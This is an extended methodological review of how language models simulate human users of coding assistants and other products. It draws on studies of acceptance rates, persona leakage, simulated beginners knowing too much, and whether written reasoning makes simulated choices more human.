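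The participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of Base-20's. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and Base-20 about 333, so each person accepted roughly 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from Base-20. Empower's rate was therefore higher because it made fewer suggestions, which was the aim of its training. Participants later deleted an average of about 10 characters from each suggestion they accepted from Empower and 13 from each they accepted from Base-20.

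Ellis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0002 for the difference in acceptance rates. That is about what a one-sided test gives if the roughly 9,700 suggestions are treated as independent. But the suggestions came from only 18 people, so the p-value is probably too low. Comparing each person's two acceptance rates would be a better test.

Simulated users accepted 67% or 32% of the suggestions from an Empower assistant built on the same small model, while people accepted 8%. The two experiments differ in too many ways for this gap to measure how unrealistic the simulated user is.

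The simulation with Gemma and the human study tested different assistants. Empower trains an assistant on the longest continuation that has a probability above 2^(−t), where t is a threshold. In the simulation, t was 0.32, so the assistant learned only continuations with a probability of at least 80%. In the human study, t was 4, which allows probabilities down to about 6%, so the assistant learned to make much longer and riskier guesses. Ellis and colleagues chose this second assistant because programmers in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

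The problems were different too, since the participants worked on two short exercises rather than competition problems. By the time they saw their first suggestion, they had spent up to 25 minutes on the exercise and may have known what they wanted to write.

The largest difference is probably how the suggestions arrived. Over 15 minutes, 208 suggestions is about one every four seconds, and 333 is about one every three, which is too fast for anyone to read while also writing code. Most of these suggestions must have vanished while the person was typing, and each one counts against the acceptance rate. The simulated user cannot ignore suggestions, and it stops to write a paragraph about each one.

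The acceptance rate also depends on what counts as accepting. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) logged 55 students in a first-year programming course who used an assistant that suggests one line at a time. On average, a student accepted 18.4 suggestions unchanged, accepted and immediately edited 17.7, accepted and immediately deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. The researchers count only the unchanged ones as accepted, which gives a rate of about 25%. Including the suggestions that students edited or deleted after accepting would raise it to about 50%. The simulated user can't edit a suggestion, so it isn't obvious which rate it should match.

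The human study doesn't test whether simulated users rank the assistants as people do either, because the simulated users were never run with Base-20. For the Llama-3.1-8B assistant, Base-20's acceptance rate would probably fall between those of Base-10 and Base. With Gemma as the user, Empower has a higher acceptance rate than both, so it would also beat Base-20, as it did with people. With Llama-70B as the user, Empower is barely above Base and far below Base-10, so it might well lose to Base-20. If it did, one simulated user would agree with the programmers and the other would not, and we couldn't have known from the prompts which to believe. Running both user models on the two assistants from the human study would have settled this with fairly little compute.

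### A lenient bug checker

The acceptance rule largely determines how the simulated user behaves. A model that follows it checks each suggestion for bugs and accepts nearly all that pass, with little regard for whether they are worth the interruption. The acceptance rate therefore roughly measures the share of suggestions in which the model found some use and no bug.

This kind of careful user is a defensible choice for comparing how well assistants help solve problems. But it has the same weakness as an LLM judge when imitating a programmer, because real programmers sometimes reject correct code and accept faulty code.

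In Hutchison and colleagues' study, the assistant occasionally suggested a wrong line on purpose, such as one that lowered a counter when the student needed to raise it. Students who accepted suggestions at a higher rate by pressing tab also accepted more of these planted errors, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept the errors too. Students who took longer to react accepted slightly fewer of them. The bug in our loop is harder to see than a counter going the wrong way, so a student in a hurry would probably accept it, but the reasoning prompt makes the model look for a bug every time.

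The prompt also omits most factors known to correlate with acceptance. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted many before, if acceptance was common in the project, and after longer pauses between suggestions. Neither the suggestion's length nor its similarity to the code above it made a notable difference.

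Jiang and colleagues' results show that two developers can differ a lot in how readily they accept code, whereas every simulated user in the Empower experiments is the same expert with no history. The results don't show that checking for bugs is the wrong test, because Jiang and colleagues didn't measure whether the code was correct or fitted what the developer intended, and they expect the fit to matter a great deal.

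They also asked a language model directly whether a developer would accept each suggestion. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, its accuracy works out to about 49%, no better than chance. A small neural network trained mainly on the histories of developers and projects reached 92%. The language model was asked to predict the developer's decision rather than play the developer, so this result doesn't test staged prompting. But it does suggest that a capable coding model may not know what programmers will accept.

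Ellis and colleagues did not test whether the stages themselves make any difference. They varied the assistant and the user model, but every simulated user went through the same sequence of reasoning and decision. Their results therefore can't show whether writing thoughts down first led the model to catch more bugs, accept more suggestions, or make choices more like a person's.

A test would be simple to set up. Researchers could save a few thousand suggestions with the code around them, and ask the user model to decide on each one with and without the reasoning stage. The reasoning prompt asks about bugs, which could lead the model to find some that aren't there, and repeats that incomplete suggestions are fine, which could make it accept more. Both versions would need to contain those sentences. Otherwise, a difference in acceptance could come from the added instructions rather than the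 extra stage.

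## The context stage: what the simulated person knows and wants

The context stage has to supply whatever a real person would bring to the decision or find on the screen. Ellis and colleagues' prompts give the programmer no history and no view of the editor. The invented cases in the table show how each part of the context could affect the programmer's choice. They use a faulty loop that compares the first number in a list with the last, from a task like those in the study.

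| Part of the context | Two versions | How the choice could change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pass the tests today, or learn Python | A learner may turn down even correct code to write it herself |
| Background | Ten years of Python, or two weeks | A beginner is less likely to know that a[-1] is the last number |
| Visible screen | Problem statement open, or closed | Without it, the programmer may not remember whether the numbers form a circle |
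| History | The last three suggestions worked, or all had bugs | After three bugs, she checks more carefully or stops reading |
| Suggestion | All three lines, or only the first | The first line alone doesn't yet contain the bad comparison |
| Presentation | Grey text at the cursor, or a diff to review | Grey text is easy to ignore, and a diff invites checking |

It is easy to misrepresent what a programmer sees on the screen, because a user model can take in a whole file at once. A real programmer sees perhaps 40 lines and looks closely at a few of them. A researcher can give the model only the code that would fit on the screen, much as PARE, a simulated phone for testing assistants, shortens the notifications its simulated user sees.

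### Background the prompt leaves out

If a prompt leaves out part of a person's background, the model fills it in from the rest of the prompt, including the assistant's behaviour. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two health coaches, one technical and one more general, who each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. The model may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and someone less active with the general one. If the less active man is happier with his coach, the coach may be better or the man may be easier to please.

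The same could happen with code. The model might play an experienced programmer when an assistant's suggestions are terse and advanced, and a beginner when they are full of comments. Comparing two such assistants would then also mean comparing two different programmers, which could ruin an effect match.

Let X be the person's full background, L the part stated in the prompt and A the assistant. A randomised experiment with people averages over the same distribution of backgrounds, P(X | L), for both assistants, but the simulation averages over P(X | A, L), which can differ between assistants.

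To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something the assistant could not have changed, and compare the answers under the two assistants. Suppose 70% of simulated programmers claim more than five years' experience after using one assistant and 40% do after using the other. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share, or 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. This distance should be near zero, though chance will keep it slightly above.

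Their remedy is to collect answers under both assistants, pick one at random, and write it into the prompt for both. This reduced the bias when the added facts were relevant to the comparison. Less relevant facts didn't help consistently and sometimes made the bias worse, so a longer persona isn't necessarily better. For code, I would specify experience and familiarity with the problem before age or hobbies.

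### A simulated user who knows too much

A model told to act as a beginner may not behave like one. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had given to questions about short texts. They asked six language models to answer the same questions in the role of a typical ten- or eleven-year-old who might not always answer correctly.

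The pupils got 69% right and the models between 95.6% and 98.5%. The more capable models were generally further from the pupils. Random guessing got only 38% right, yet its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was. (The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.52 for guessing and 0.63 to 0.77 for the models.)

Balog and Bakken also told two of the models to act as a below-average student, and one model largely ignored the instruction. Changing correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average score matched the pupils' was no better, because the mistakes then had almost nothing to do with which questions the pupils found hard.

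Taking information away worked better. The model first read the text and wrote down at most four facts from it. The researchers then removed the text, and the model answered from those facts alone. The gap in average accuracy fell from 27–30 percentage points to 3–13, depending on the model. Keeping a random selection of facts worked about as well, so the limit seems to matter more than how the model chooses what to remember.

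This corrected how many mistakes the simulated pupils made much better than which questions they got wrong. Balog and Bakken measured how well the difficulty of each question for simulated pupils correlated with its difficulty for real ones. The correlation between two halves of the real pupils was 0.90. For the four-fact method it was between 0.22 and 0.38, lower than the 0.41 for random guessing. Guessing probably does this well because some question formats are easier both to guess and to answer. A version that let the model see the question first and keep two facts reached 0.29 to 0.46, but its average accuracy still differed from that of real pupils by 23 to 28 points. Both versions therefore fall well short of imitating how a child reads, even where the average accuracy looks right.

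Simulating web searches poses a similar problem, because people search for things they don't yet know. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) used 100 short stories about someone who needs information, and the first searches that 263 crowd workers had typed after reading them. Eight language models wrote 77,004 searches for the same stories. In one story, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to the UK. A person might search for the symptoms in humans, but one model searched for NHS guidance on "classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", the sort of term the person would learn from the results.

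Ma and colleagues flagged a term if it was missing from the story and from every worker's searches but prominent in the relevant documents. With an ordinary prompt, 33.5% of the models' searches contained at least one flagged term. The figure fell to 20.7% when the prompt included an instruction to stay within the story and an example, and rose to 41.5% with an instruction to be an expert.

These percentages probably overstate the problem. Human annotators checked 220 flagged terms and judged that only 45.5% would require research. Most of the others were terms that people could know but would be unlikely to type in a first search. Flagged terms explained less than 2% of the overall variation in search quality, although removing them from a search hurt its results more than removing other words did. So the leak can improve a search engine's results on particular queries but has little effect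 on its average score.

Filtering worked better than instructions here too. Ma and colleagues chose among hundreds of searches per story and found one with no flagged terms for 99 of the 100 stories. But their filter requires real people's searches and a set of relevant documents, and a researcher testing a new assistant may have neither.

Instructing a model to know less fails because the instruction only adds text to the prompt. It can make ignorant-sounding answers more likely, but the model's parameters don't change, and the model can still read the passage that contains the answer. The model also has to judge what the person wouldn't know, and models are poor at this. Ma and colleagues had six models classify the same terms as the annotators. The models marked as common knowledge 16% to 32% of the terms that the annotators thought required research.

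Deleting text from the prompt removes only what the model would have learned from that text. The model still has what it learned in training, such as how Python treats a[-1]. Balog and Bakken concede that their simulated pupils likewise still have an adult model's command of language. A weaker user model may therefore work better for simulating a beginner. Balog and Bakken's two closest matches in average accuracy came from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, not from the strongest models they tried.

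### Information that leaks between stages

Splitting a simulation into several prompts doesn't separate the information in them if each prompt repeats the earlier ones. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, had this problem when they simulated a group decision. They first put 748 people into 187 groups of four and asked them to imagine being stranded at sea. Each person chose the more useful item from each of several pairs and rated their confidence. The group then discussed the choices and elected a leader, whose score on a similar task affected everyone's pay. In 88 groups, people could see each other's names and pronouns, and in the other 99 they saw only animal aliases.

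Language models then played the same people. The prompt for each stage contained the person's profile, the model's answers from earlier stages and the current task. The models read the real group's discussion instead of holding their own, because discussions between models had gone in directions the human ones never took.

In the groups with visible names, the Gemini simulation elected the same leader as the real group 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The match weakened when participants had aliases and disappeared when the prompt included no demographic information, so the profile influenced the result. The Claude simulation seldom matched the human choice in the groups with visible names because it chose better leaders. Its leaders scored on average 2% below the best member of their group, whereas the real leaders scored 14.5% below.

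Qian and colleagues warn that "poorly delineated context can cause over-conditioning across stages". That is, earlier material influences the answer too much if the prompt doesn't clearly separate it from the current task. They noticed this during about ten rounds of prompt revision on fewer than 100 participants, and they don't report how large the effect was. They also didn't run a single-prompt version of the simulation, so the 46% can't be used to tell whether using stages helped.

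Their published example shows that a history can contradict itself. The simulated participant chooses army rations over plastic sheeting, with a confidence of 10 out of 10. The prompt then includes the real group's discussion, in which the same participant writes that he chose the sheeting. The prompt also labels all five discussions as being about a seat cushion and a mirror, though four are about other items. The model has to vote for a leader based on this history.

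In a simulation of code suggestions, information can leak from both later and earlier steps. Ellis and colleagues put their rule for accepting code in the system prompt, so the model has the rule before it starts to assess the suggestion. And if the conversation keeps every earlier round, the model also has the exact wording of its assessment from twenty rounds ago, which a programmer would have mostly forgotten.

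Balog and Bakken's design avoids the second problem by starting the answering step with only the facts the model wrote down. A researcher could similarly give each stage a fresh prompt with a short note on how earlier suggestions turned out. To check for leaks, the researcher could change an earlier detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the choices change.

### A person with no prior view

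A programmer often has the next line in mind when a suggestion appears. But Ellis and colleagues' simulated user sees the suggestion before stating what it would write, so it has no plan of its own to favor over the suggestion.

Research on advice suggests that the simulated person's context matters. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi et al., 2026) summarises earlier findings that people are less likely to take advice when they are confident in their first judgement, and more likely when the task is hard or the adviser seems reliable. People typically give advice only 20% to 30% of the weight in their final judgement.

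In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, 130 people judged two moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then read a counterargument written by ChatGPT. Afterwards, 32% reversed their judgement in one dilemma and 37% in the other, though some might have done so without the counterargument. Finding the judgement difficult predicted reversal in both dilemmas, while lower confidence predicted it in only one.

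Two studies suggest that AI advice has less effect on people who are more confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Higher confidence was associated with lower odds of switching to the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58), a difference that would reduce a 50% chance of switching to about 37%. The cases came from only 27 people, and the researchers did this analysis after the fact. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a language model's answer improved accuracy by 6.4 percentage points less for people with above-median confidence than for the rest.

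One possible remedy is to have the simulated user commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion. The researcher would give the user model the code so far and ask what it would write next and how sure it is. In our example, it might write "for i in range(1, n):" with a confidence of 8 out of 10. The suggested "for i in range(n):" would conflict with that answer, and the simulated user might reject it without working out what a[-1] does.

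This extra step is a proposal that doesn't seem to have been tested on simulated users who accept or reject suggestions. Qian and colleagues had simulated participants record a first answer and a confidence rating before reading the discussion, but they didn't run a version without this step for comparison.

The closest evidence comes from models answering as themselves. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then showed them advice that agreed, disagreed or was blank. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. Some of the changes when it couldn't are due to the randomness of sampling a second time. Still, seeing its first answer does seem to make a model more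 likely to keep it, as it does with people.

The effect may be too strong or too weak, however. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the models gave opposing advice far more weight, relative to supporting advice, than Bayes' rule implies. A simulated user could therefore be too stubborn in general but give in too easily when contradicted. The first answer would also draw on knowledge the simulated user shouldn't have, so a simulated beginner might commit to a line of code that an expert would write.

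Some programmers have no plan, particularly when they ask for a suggestion because they are stuck. The extra step should allow "I don't know yet" as an answer, and its confidence ratings would need checking against those of real programmers. Each round of Ellis and colleagues' simulation can already take four model calls, and this step would add a fifth.

### How the suggestion appears

Real people also respond to the way an interface presents a suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled quotes from conversations about topics such as vaccines, with five people per quote. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either listed under the quote or already highlighted on the form.

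In one set of 200 quotes, all five people chose GPT-4's label for 8% of the quotes when they saw no suggestions, and for 38% when the suggested labels were pre-highlighted. Across all the ways of presenting the suggestions, the figure ranged from 28% to 38%. Seeing a suggestion therefore accounted for at least 20 points of the 30-point increase, and highlighting it for at most 10. Ten points is still a large difference, given that the suggested labels were the same.

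A text prompt usually leaves out how the assistant's suggestions are displayed. A user model gets much the same list of labels whether a person would see it under the quote or highlighted on the form. Ellis and colleagues' user model reads a diff, whereas a programmer sees grey text that vanishes if she keeps typing. A researcher can describe the display in the prompt, or give a screenshot to a model that reads images, but neither makes one option take less effort than another for the model. If two assistants differ mainly in how they display their suggestions, I would test them on people.

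## The reasoning stage: whether stated reasons make choices more human

The main argument for a reasoning stage is that writing about a suggestion before accepting or rejecting it should make the user model inspect the code instead of answering on a first impression. The written reasoning can then influence the choice, and researchers can check it. If a simulated programmer rejects half of all suggestions, researchers can read its stated reasons and may find that most of the rejections cite bugs that don't exist.

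Call everything in the prompt x and the reasoning r. The probability of accepting is then

P(accept | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(accept | x, r)

where the sum covers all the reasoning the model might write. So acceptance depends on what the model tends to notice and on how much each observation affects its decision.

Suppose the model accepts the faulty loop from earlier, which compares the first number in a list with the last, 5% of the time when it notices the bug and 95% of the time when it misses it. If its reasoning catches the bug in 90% of runs, it accepts the loop 14% of the time overall. Hurried programmers who decide in the same way but catch the bug only 20% of the time would accept it 77% of the time. Getting even better at finding the bug would make the model less like these programmers.

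Whether reasoning helps therefore depends on what it is supposed to improve.

| Possible benefit | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| More correct choices | Count the faulty suggestions the model rejects and the sound ones it accepts |
| More human choices | Compare the choices with what people did with the same suggestions |
| Better explanations only | Change the reasoning and see whether the choice changes too |

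### Three other designs

Ellis and colleagues' prompt uses the reasoning stage mainly to look for bugs. Other simulators use it to keep track of a conversation, reconsider a first choice, or judge an assistant's work against a list.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that book flights, handle shop orders and set reminders. The model simulating the user receives a persona and a summary of the task, then two prompts after every message from the assistant. The reflection prompt contains the conversation so far and asks the model to consider its role, the stage of the conversation and the assistant's last reply, but tells it not to answer the assistant yet. The response prompt adds these reflections to the conversation and asks only for the user's next message.

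Most of this reflection keeps track of the task's progress. The prompts tell the model not to skip any part of the task, not to mistake the assistant's suggestions for completed actions, and to stop only when everything is done. A user with an expert persona gives complete information, while one with a non-expert persona leaves out details until the assistant asks for them. On easy airline tasks, an assistant based on Mistral Nemo completed 87% of the steps on average with the expert and 49% with the non-expert. GPT-5 completed 92% with both.

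People who checked the simulated users found errors in 6–12% of cases, which Chong and colleagues attribute to problems with following instructions. This is a good result for a user that has to stick to a script, but it doesn't show that real customers would have said the same things. The main experiments vary the persona and the assistant but always include the reflection, so they can't show what the reflection contributes.

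*SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) puts most of the reasoning after a first choice. Its simulated users browse pages of recommended films, books or games and decide which to try and which to skip. The user model makes a tentative choice, gives a reason and cites evidence from the user's history. It then checks for contradictions, such as picking a horror film for someone who hates horror. If it finds one, or has too little evidence, it retrieves more of the user's history and decides again.

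A similar process controls what the simulated user does next, such as turning the page or leaving. The model picks an action, then writes questions about it, such as "What would happen if you exited the system now?" It estimates how each outcome would affect the user's satisfaction and tiredness, scores how well the answers support the action, and changes the action if the score is low. In our loop, a simulated programmer might tentatively accept, ask what happens with the list 3 1 2, and then reject.

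These checks make a simulated user more consistent, but people are not always consistent. Someone who dislikes horror may still watch a horror film because a friend suggested it. Bougie and Watanabe added the questions partly to prevent "premature exits", which they treat as poor decisions. But real people leave early too, so a simulator meant to predict when they leave should sometimes leave early.

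The complete SimUSER system has some support from real behaviour. Across 55 past experiments with food recommendations, its estimates of how many pages people would visit correlated better with the real results than two earlier simulators' estimates did. In another test, the simulated users had to turn down items that real people had been shown and ignored. Their choices were about 5% less coherent than when the unsuitable items were random, but they still did better than the earlier simulators. However, SimUSER differs from those simulators in its personas and memory too, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of revising a choice. Bougie and Watanabe also report high scores for human-likeness, but GPT-4o, not people, gave those scores.

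### Replaying real coding sessions

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) starts from recordings of real people working with coding agents, assistants that edit and run code by themselves. Language models turn each recording into a list of the person's requests, with criteria for satisfying each one and conditions for raising it. In one recording, the person asked for a small change to a help command and then had the change reviewed. The review suggested adding a short hint for users, and the person asked for that too. In a replay, the request for a hint is therefore blocked until a review suggests one.

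Each time a new agent finishes a turn, the simulated user goes through a cycle of three steps:

1. Assess: a language model judges whether the agent has met the criteria and whether the conditions for other requests now hold. It writes a reason for each judgement.
2. Update: ordinary code uses these judgements to change the status of each request, for example from blocked to open.
3. Respond: a language model chooses among the open and unfinished requests and writes the next message in the person's style. It can see the reasons why any criteria remain unmet.

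In one replay of the help command, the new agent's change also affected cases it shouldn't have, so the simulated user asked for a correction. The review didn't suggest a hint, and the simulated user never asked for one. In another replay, the simulated user asked for a hint after the review suggested it.

Kim and colleagues compared this design with three other simulated users on 89 recorded sessions. One follows a script of the person's recorded messages, with conditions for sending each. Another plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time. The third gets the same requests and criteria as SWE-WhatIf, but only a plain instruction to reply as the user. An LLM judge scored the simulated replies from 0 to 100 for similarity to the real ones.

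| Simulated user | Similarity, single replies | Similarity, three replies in a row | Win rate in adaptation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% |
| Scripted messages | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% |
| Terse colleague | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6% |
| Plain instruction | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1% |

When the researchers paraphrased the sessions and merged some messages, SWE-WhatIf's lead over the scripted user almost disappeared, with average scores of 45.1 and 44.7.

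The adaptation test checks whether the simulated user responds sensibly to an agent that behaves differently from the recorded one. Kim and colleagues instructed one agent to repeat the actions that the real person had objected to and another to avoid them. They scored each replay as

s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where s is the percentage of goals met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the agent meets 80% of the goals and the real person sent five messages, the score is 60 when the simulated user needs seven messages and 120 when it needs three.

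The agent that avoids the objectionable actions should usually score higher. With SWE-WhatIf, this agent had a win rate of 66.3%, scoring higher on 52 tasks and lower on 23. With the other three simulated users, its win rate was not significantly different from 50%. This is good evidence that SWE-WhatIf responds to what the agent does, though the significance tests compare each simulator with chance, not with the other simulators.

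The plain instruction is the closest thing here to a prompt without stages. It includes the same list of requests, but no assessment of them or record of their status. It also lacks the profile of the person's writing style, though SWE-WhatIf still had a win rate of 62.9% without that profile.

The extra stages seem to improve the timing of requests more than their content. SWE-WhatIf scored 49.5 on content for single replies and the plain version 36.6, but for three replies in a row the scores were nearly equal, at 42.7 and 42.2. The plain version made requests too early in 78% of its replays, compared with 33% for SWE-WhatIf, though over three replies it covered much of the same content. It isn't clear how much of the better timing comes from the written reasons and how much from the code that blocks requests until their conditions hold.

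Kim and colleagues also replayed the sessions of 16 people who use coding agents. Only four were software engineers, and six had non-technical jobs. The participants said that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Three complained that their simulated selves kept insisting on something they would have dropped. After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 changed their ranking of the three agents. The replays influenced them, but Kim and colleagues did not then have the participants work with the agents to check whether the new rankings were right.

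Kim and colleagues point out that their simulated user reads the result of every action the agent takes, while a real person may only skim the results.

### People's reasons and models' reasons

Even if real users think about a suggestion, the model's reasoning might differ from theirs. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, compared human and model reasoning about sunscreen. They showed 94 women in India three invented products: an Ayurvedic sunscreen, a dermatologist's sunscreen and an expensive Korean one. Each woman rated how likely she was to buy each product, on a scale from 1 to 5, and explained why, which gave 282 judgements.

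Language models sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and feel on the skin. Each reason counted as +1 if it favored buying, −1 if it opposed buying and 0 if it was absent. Pandey and Jajoo then fitted a statistical model to predict a woman's rating, and tested it on women left out of the fitting.

Predictions based only on each woman's background and the product's features were off by 0.863 points on average. Adding her reasons cut the error to 0.625. When the predictions also used her ratings of how believable and how different the product was, adding her reasons cut the error from 0.717 to 0.564.

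Pandey and Jajoo then replaced the women's reasons with reasons from language models. The models had not seen the woman's rating or explanation for the product they were writing about. In the first version, a model wrote survey answers as the respondent. In the second, it wrote sceptical, balanced and enthusiastic answers for each woman, and the prompts also included what she had written about the other two products. In the third, a model predicted the reasons directly, but only for 30 difficult cases. The table shows the average error with each set of reasons.

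| Reasons used | All 282 judgements | 30 difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's own | 0.625 | 1.278 |
| None | 0.918 | 1.760 |
| Women's reasons, shuffled | 1.001 | 1.853 |
| From simulated survey answers | 1.140 | not tested |
| From sceptical, balanced and enthusiastic answers | 1.013 | not tested |
| Predicted directly | not tested | 2.276 |

(The error with no reasons is 0.918 here and 0.863 above because this statistical model was fitted with reasons and then had them removed.)

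All three kinds of model-written reasons did worse than both no reasons and reasons shuffled between judgements. Pandey and Jajoo found that the models often repeated the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her well enough, while a model might list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy.

The models were particularly bad at anticipating objections. The simulated survey answers contained 56% of the reasons women gave for buying but only 23% of their reasons against. The directly predicted reasons included 91% and 38%. A user model with the same bias would accept too many suggestions. The bias may be weaker with code, since a diff isn't an advertisement. But a suggestion can come with a confident comment about what it does, and the user model's reasoning may repeat that comment.

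Another way to predict the rating is directly from the sceptical, balanced and enthusiastic answers, by measuring how similar each one is to statements such as "I would definitely buy this". This gave an error of 0.867, compared with 1.013 when the rating was predicted from the reasons. So the general attitude of the simulated answers was more informative than the reasons in them. But the error was no lower than the 0.863 from a statistical model that used only background and product features, although that model had the advantage of being fitted to other women's ratings.

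The women's own reasons deserve some scepticism too, because they wrote them after giving their ratings. A woman who has just chosen 2 out of 5 will naturally write something negative, whether or not that put her off. Counting the positive and negative points in her explanation gave an error of 0.593, slightly lower than the 0.625 from using the seven kinds of reason. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning whether she liked the product, which is close to learning her rating.

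The models may also have lacked the information to do much better. Classifiers trained on the women's coded reasons were only modestly successful at predicting those reasons from background and product features. Longer reasoning about a person's background won't help predict her objections if the background doesn't contain that information.

### More consistent, but not more human

Other studies compare the choices of models with and without step-by-step reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made models more rational in the economist's sense. Their preferences more often followed rules such as transitivity, which requires a model that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C.

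Reasoning also moved the models towards choosing the option with the highest expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by probability. Given a choice between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100, an expected-value maximiser gambles, because the gamble is worth $10 on average. A small model, Qwen3-4B, switched sharply from the safe option to the gamble around the point where their expected values were equal. It also showed little sign of loss aversion, people's tendency to care more about losses than about equal gains.

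Accepting a suggestion is a gamble, so the choice depends on how a programmer weighs losses against gains. Suppose a suggestion has an 80% chance of being right and saving 20 seconds, and a 20% chance of being wrong and losing 60. Its expected value is 16 − 12 = 4 seconds saved, so an expected-value maximiser accepts it. A programmer who counts lost seconds double gets 16 − 24 = −8 and rejects it.

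If a better assistant raises the chance of being right to 90%, the maximiser still accepts, so its acceptance rate doesn't change. The loss-averse programmer now gets 18 − 12 = 6 and starts to accept. A simulation made up of maximisers would show no effect from the improvement, which is a failure of effect match.

However, Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made some effects of emotion more human. In published studies, frightened people tend to avoid risks and angry people tend to take them. Models that reasoned reproduced the direction of such shifts more faithfully. In one test, a player can accept a share of some money or reject it, in which case neither player gets anything. Qwen3-4B rejected unfair shares more often when the researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people do.

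The size of these shifts depended on how the researchers induced the emotion. When the prompt told the model it was even mildly afraid, the model never gambled. Changing the model's internal activations instead produced smaller and less reliable shifts, but they looked more like people's. Staged prompts normally state the emotion in words, so if the context stage says that a programmer is a little annoyed, the reasoning stage may turn this into a reason to reject nearly everything. The human data in these comparisons also come from earlier publications, which the models may have seen in training.

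*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 175 people who had played the same game. In each of 144 rounds, players chose one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe. Nobody told them which potions to choose, so their choices show what people try to learn.

People chose the right ingredients 40% of the time on average, though individuals varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than that even without instructions to reason. Asking them to think step by step raised their scores further and made repeated runs of the same model more alike.

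Reasoning had much less effect on which potions the models chose. The main exception was Gemini, which had previously repeated its last choice about as often as people did. With reasoning, it repeated itself less than people and rotated through the potions more, perhaps because it learned the recipes sooner and had more time left to practise them. A few other measures moved closer to people's. For example, Qwen3 32B on average no longer favoured potions late in the list, a bias that people don't have. Molinaro and colleagues conclude that reasoning had little effect on how human the models' behaviour was overall.

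A study of shopping choices supports the same conclusion. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard product and a premium one in a set of 140,000 trials. Like people, every model picked the premium product more often when the prompt framed the purchase as a treat. The theory of human choice they tested attributes this to people caring more about quality and less about price when buying a treat, but only 26% of model-framing combinations showed both changes. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably make the models more human-like, and it sometimes made them more sensitive to the framing. The study compared the models with the theory and earlier findings, not with new participants.

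None of these tasks involves accepting code, but the results suggest that reasoning fairly reliably improves correctness and consistency, while its effect on how closely a model resembles people depends on the model and on what people get wrong. When people fail because a problem is hard, a model that solves it will resemble them less. Reasoning may help more when people choose deliberately and a quick answer from the model would miss something they consider.

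### Whether the written reasons drove the choice

Reading the reasoning is a useful check only if the reasoning affected the choice. A model could choose "reject" as soon as it reads the code and then write a paragraph to justify it, much as some of the women may have justified their sunscreen ratings.

A researcher could test this by taking one run in which the model noticed the faulty comparison and another in which it didn't, swapping their reasoning paragraphs, and asking for the decisions again. If the decisions switch with the paragraphs, the text matters, and if they stay the same, the model is deciding mostly from the code. The researcher should first remove any explicit verdict from the paragraphs, such as "I would reject this", because the model may simply repeat it.

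An explanation could pass this test and still omit something that influenced what the model wrote. For example, a simulated programmer might accept the same code more often when the prompt says that a famous company made the assistant, even though its reasoning discusses only the code. Researchers would find that influence by changing the company's name, not by reading the reasoning.

In experiments with emotion, Tak and colleagues changed a model's activations, and its reasoning took on an emotional tone, but the model had no way to report that this change was the cause. The reasoning was more revealing when the prompt described the emotion. Their illustration of a model told to feel fear includes the line "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles". A frightened person wouldn't reason like that, so the line would show a researcher that the model is following an instruction.

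SWE-WhatIf partly avoids the problem by using code for the update step. If the model judges that a condition doesn't hold, the code keeps the request blocked, so the judgement has a known effect. The model's written reason for the judgement could still be an after-the-fact justification, and the model can still choose any open request.

### Comparing staged and single prompts

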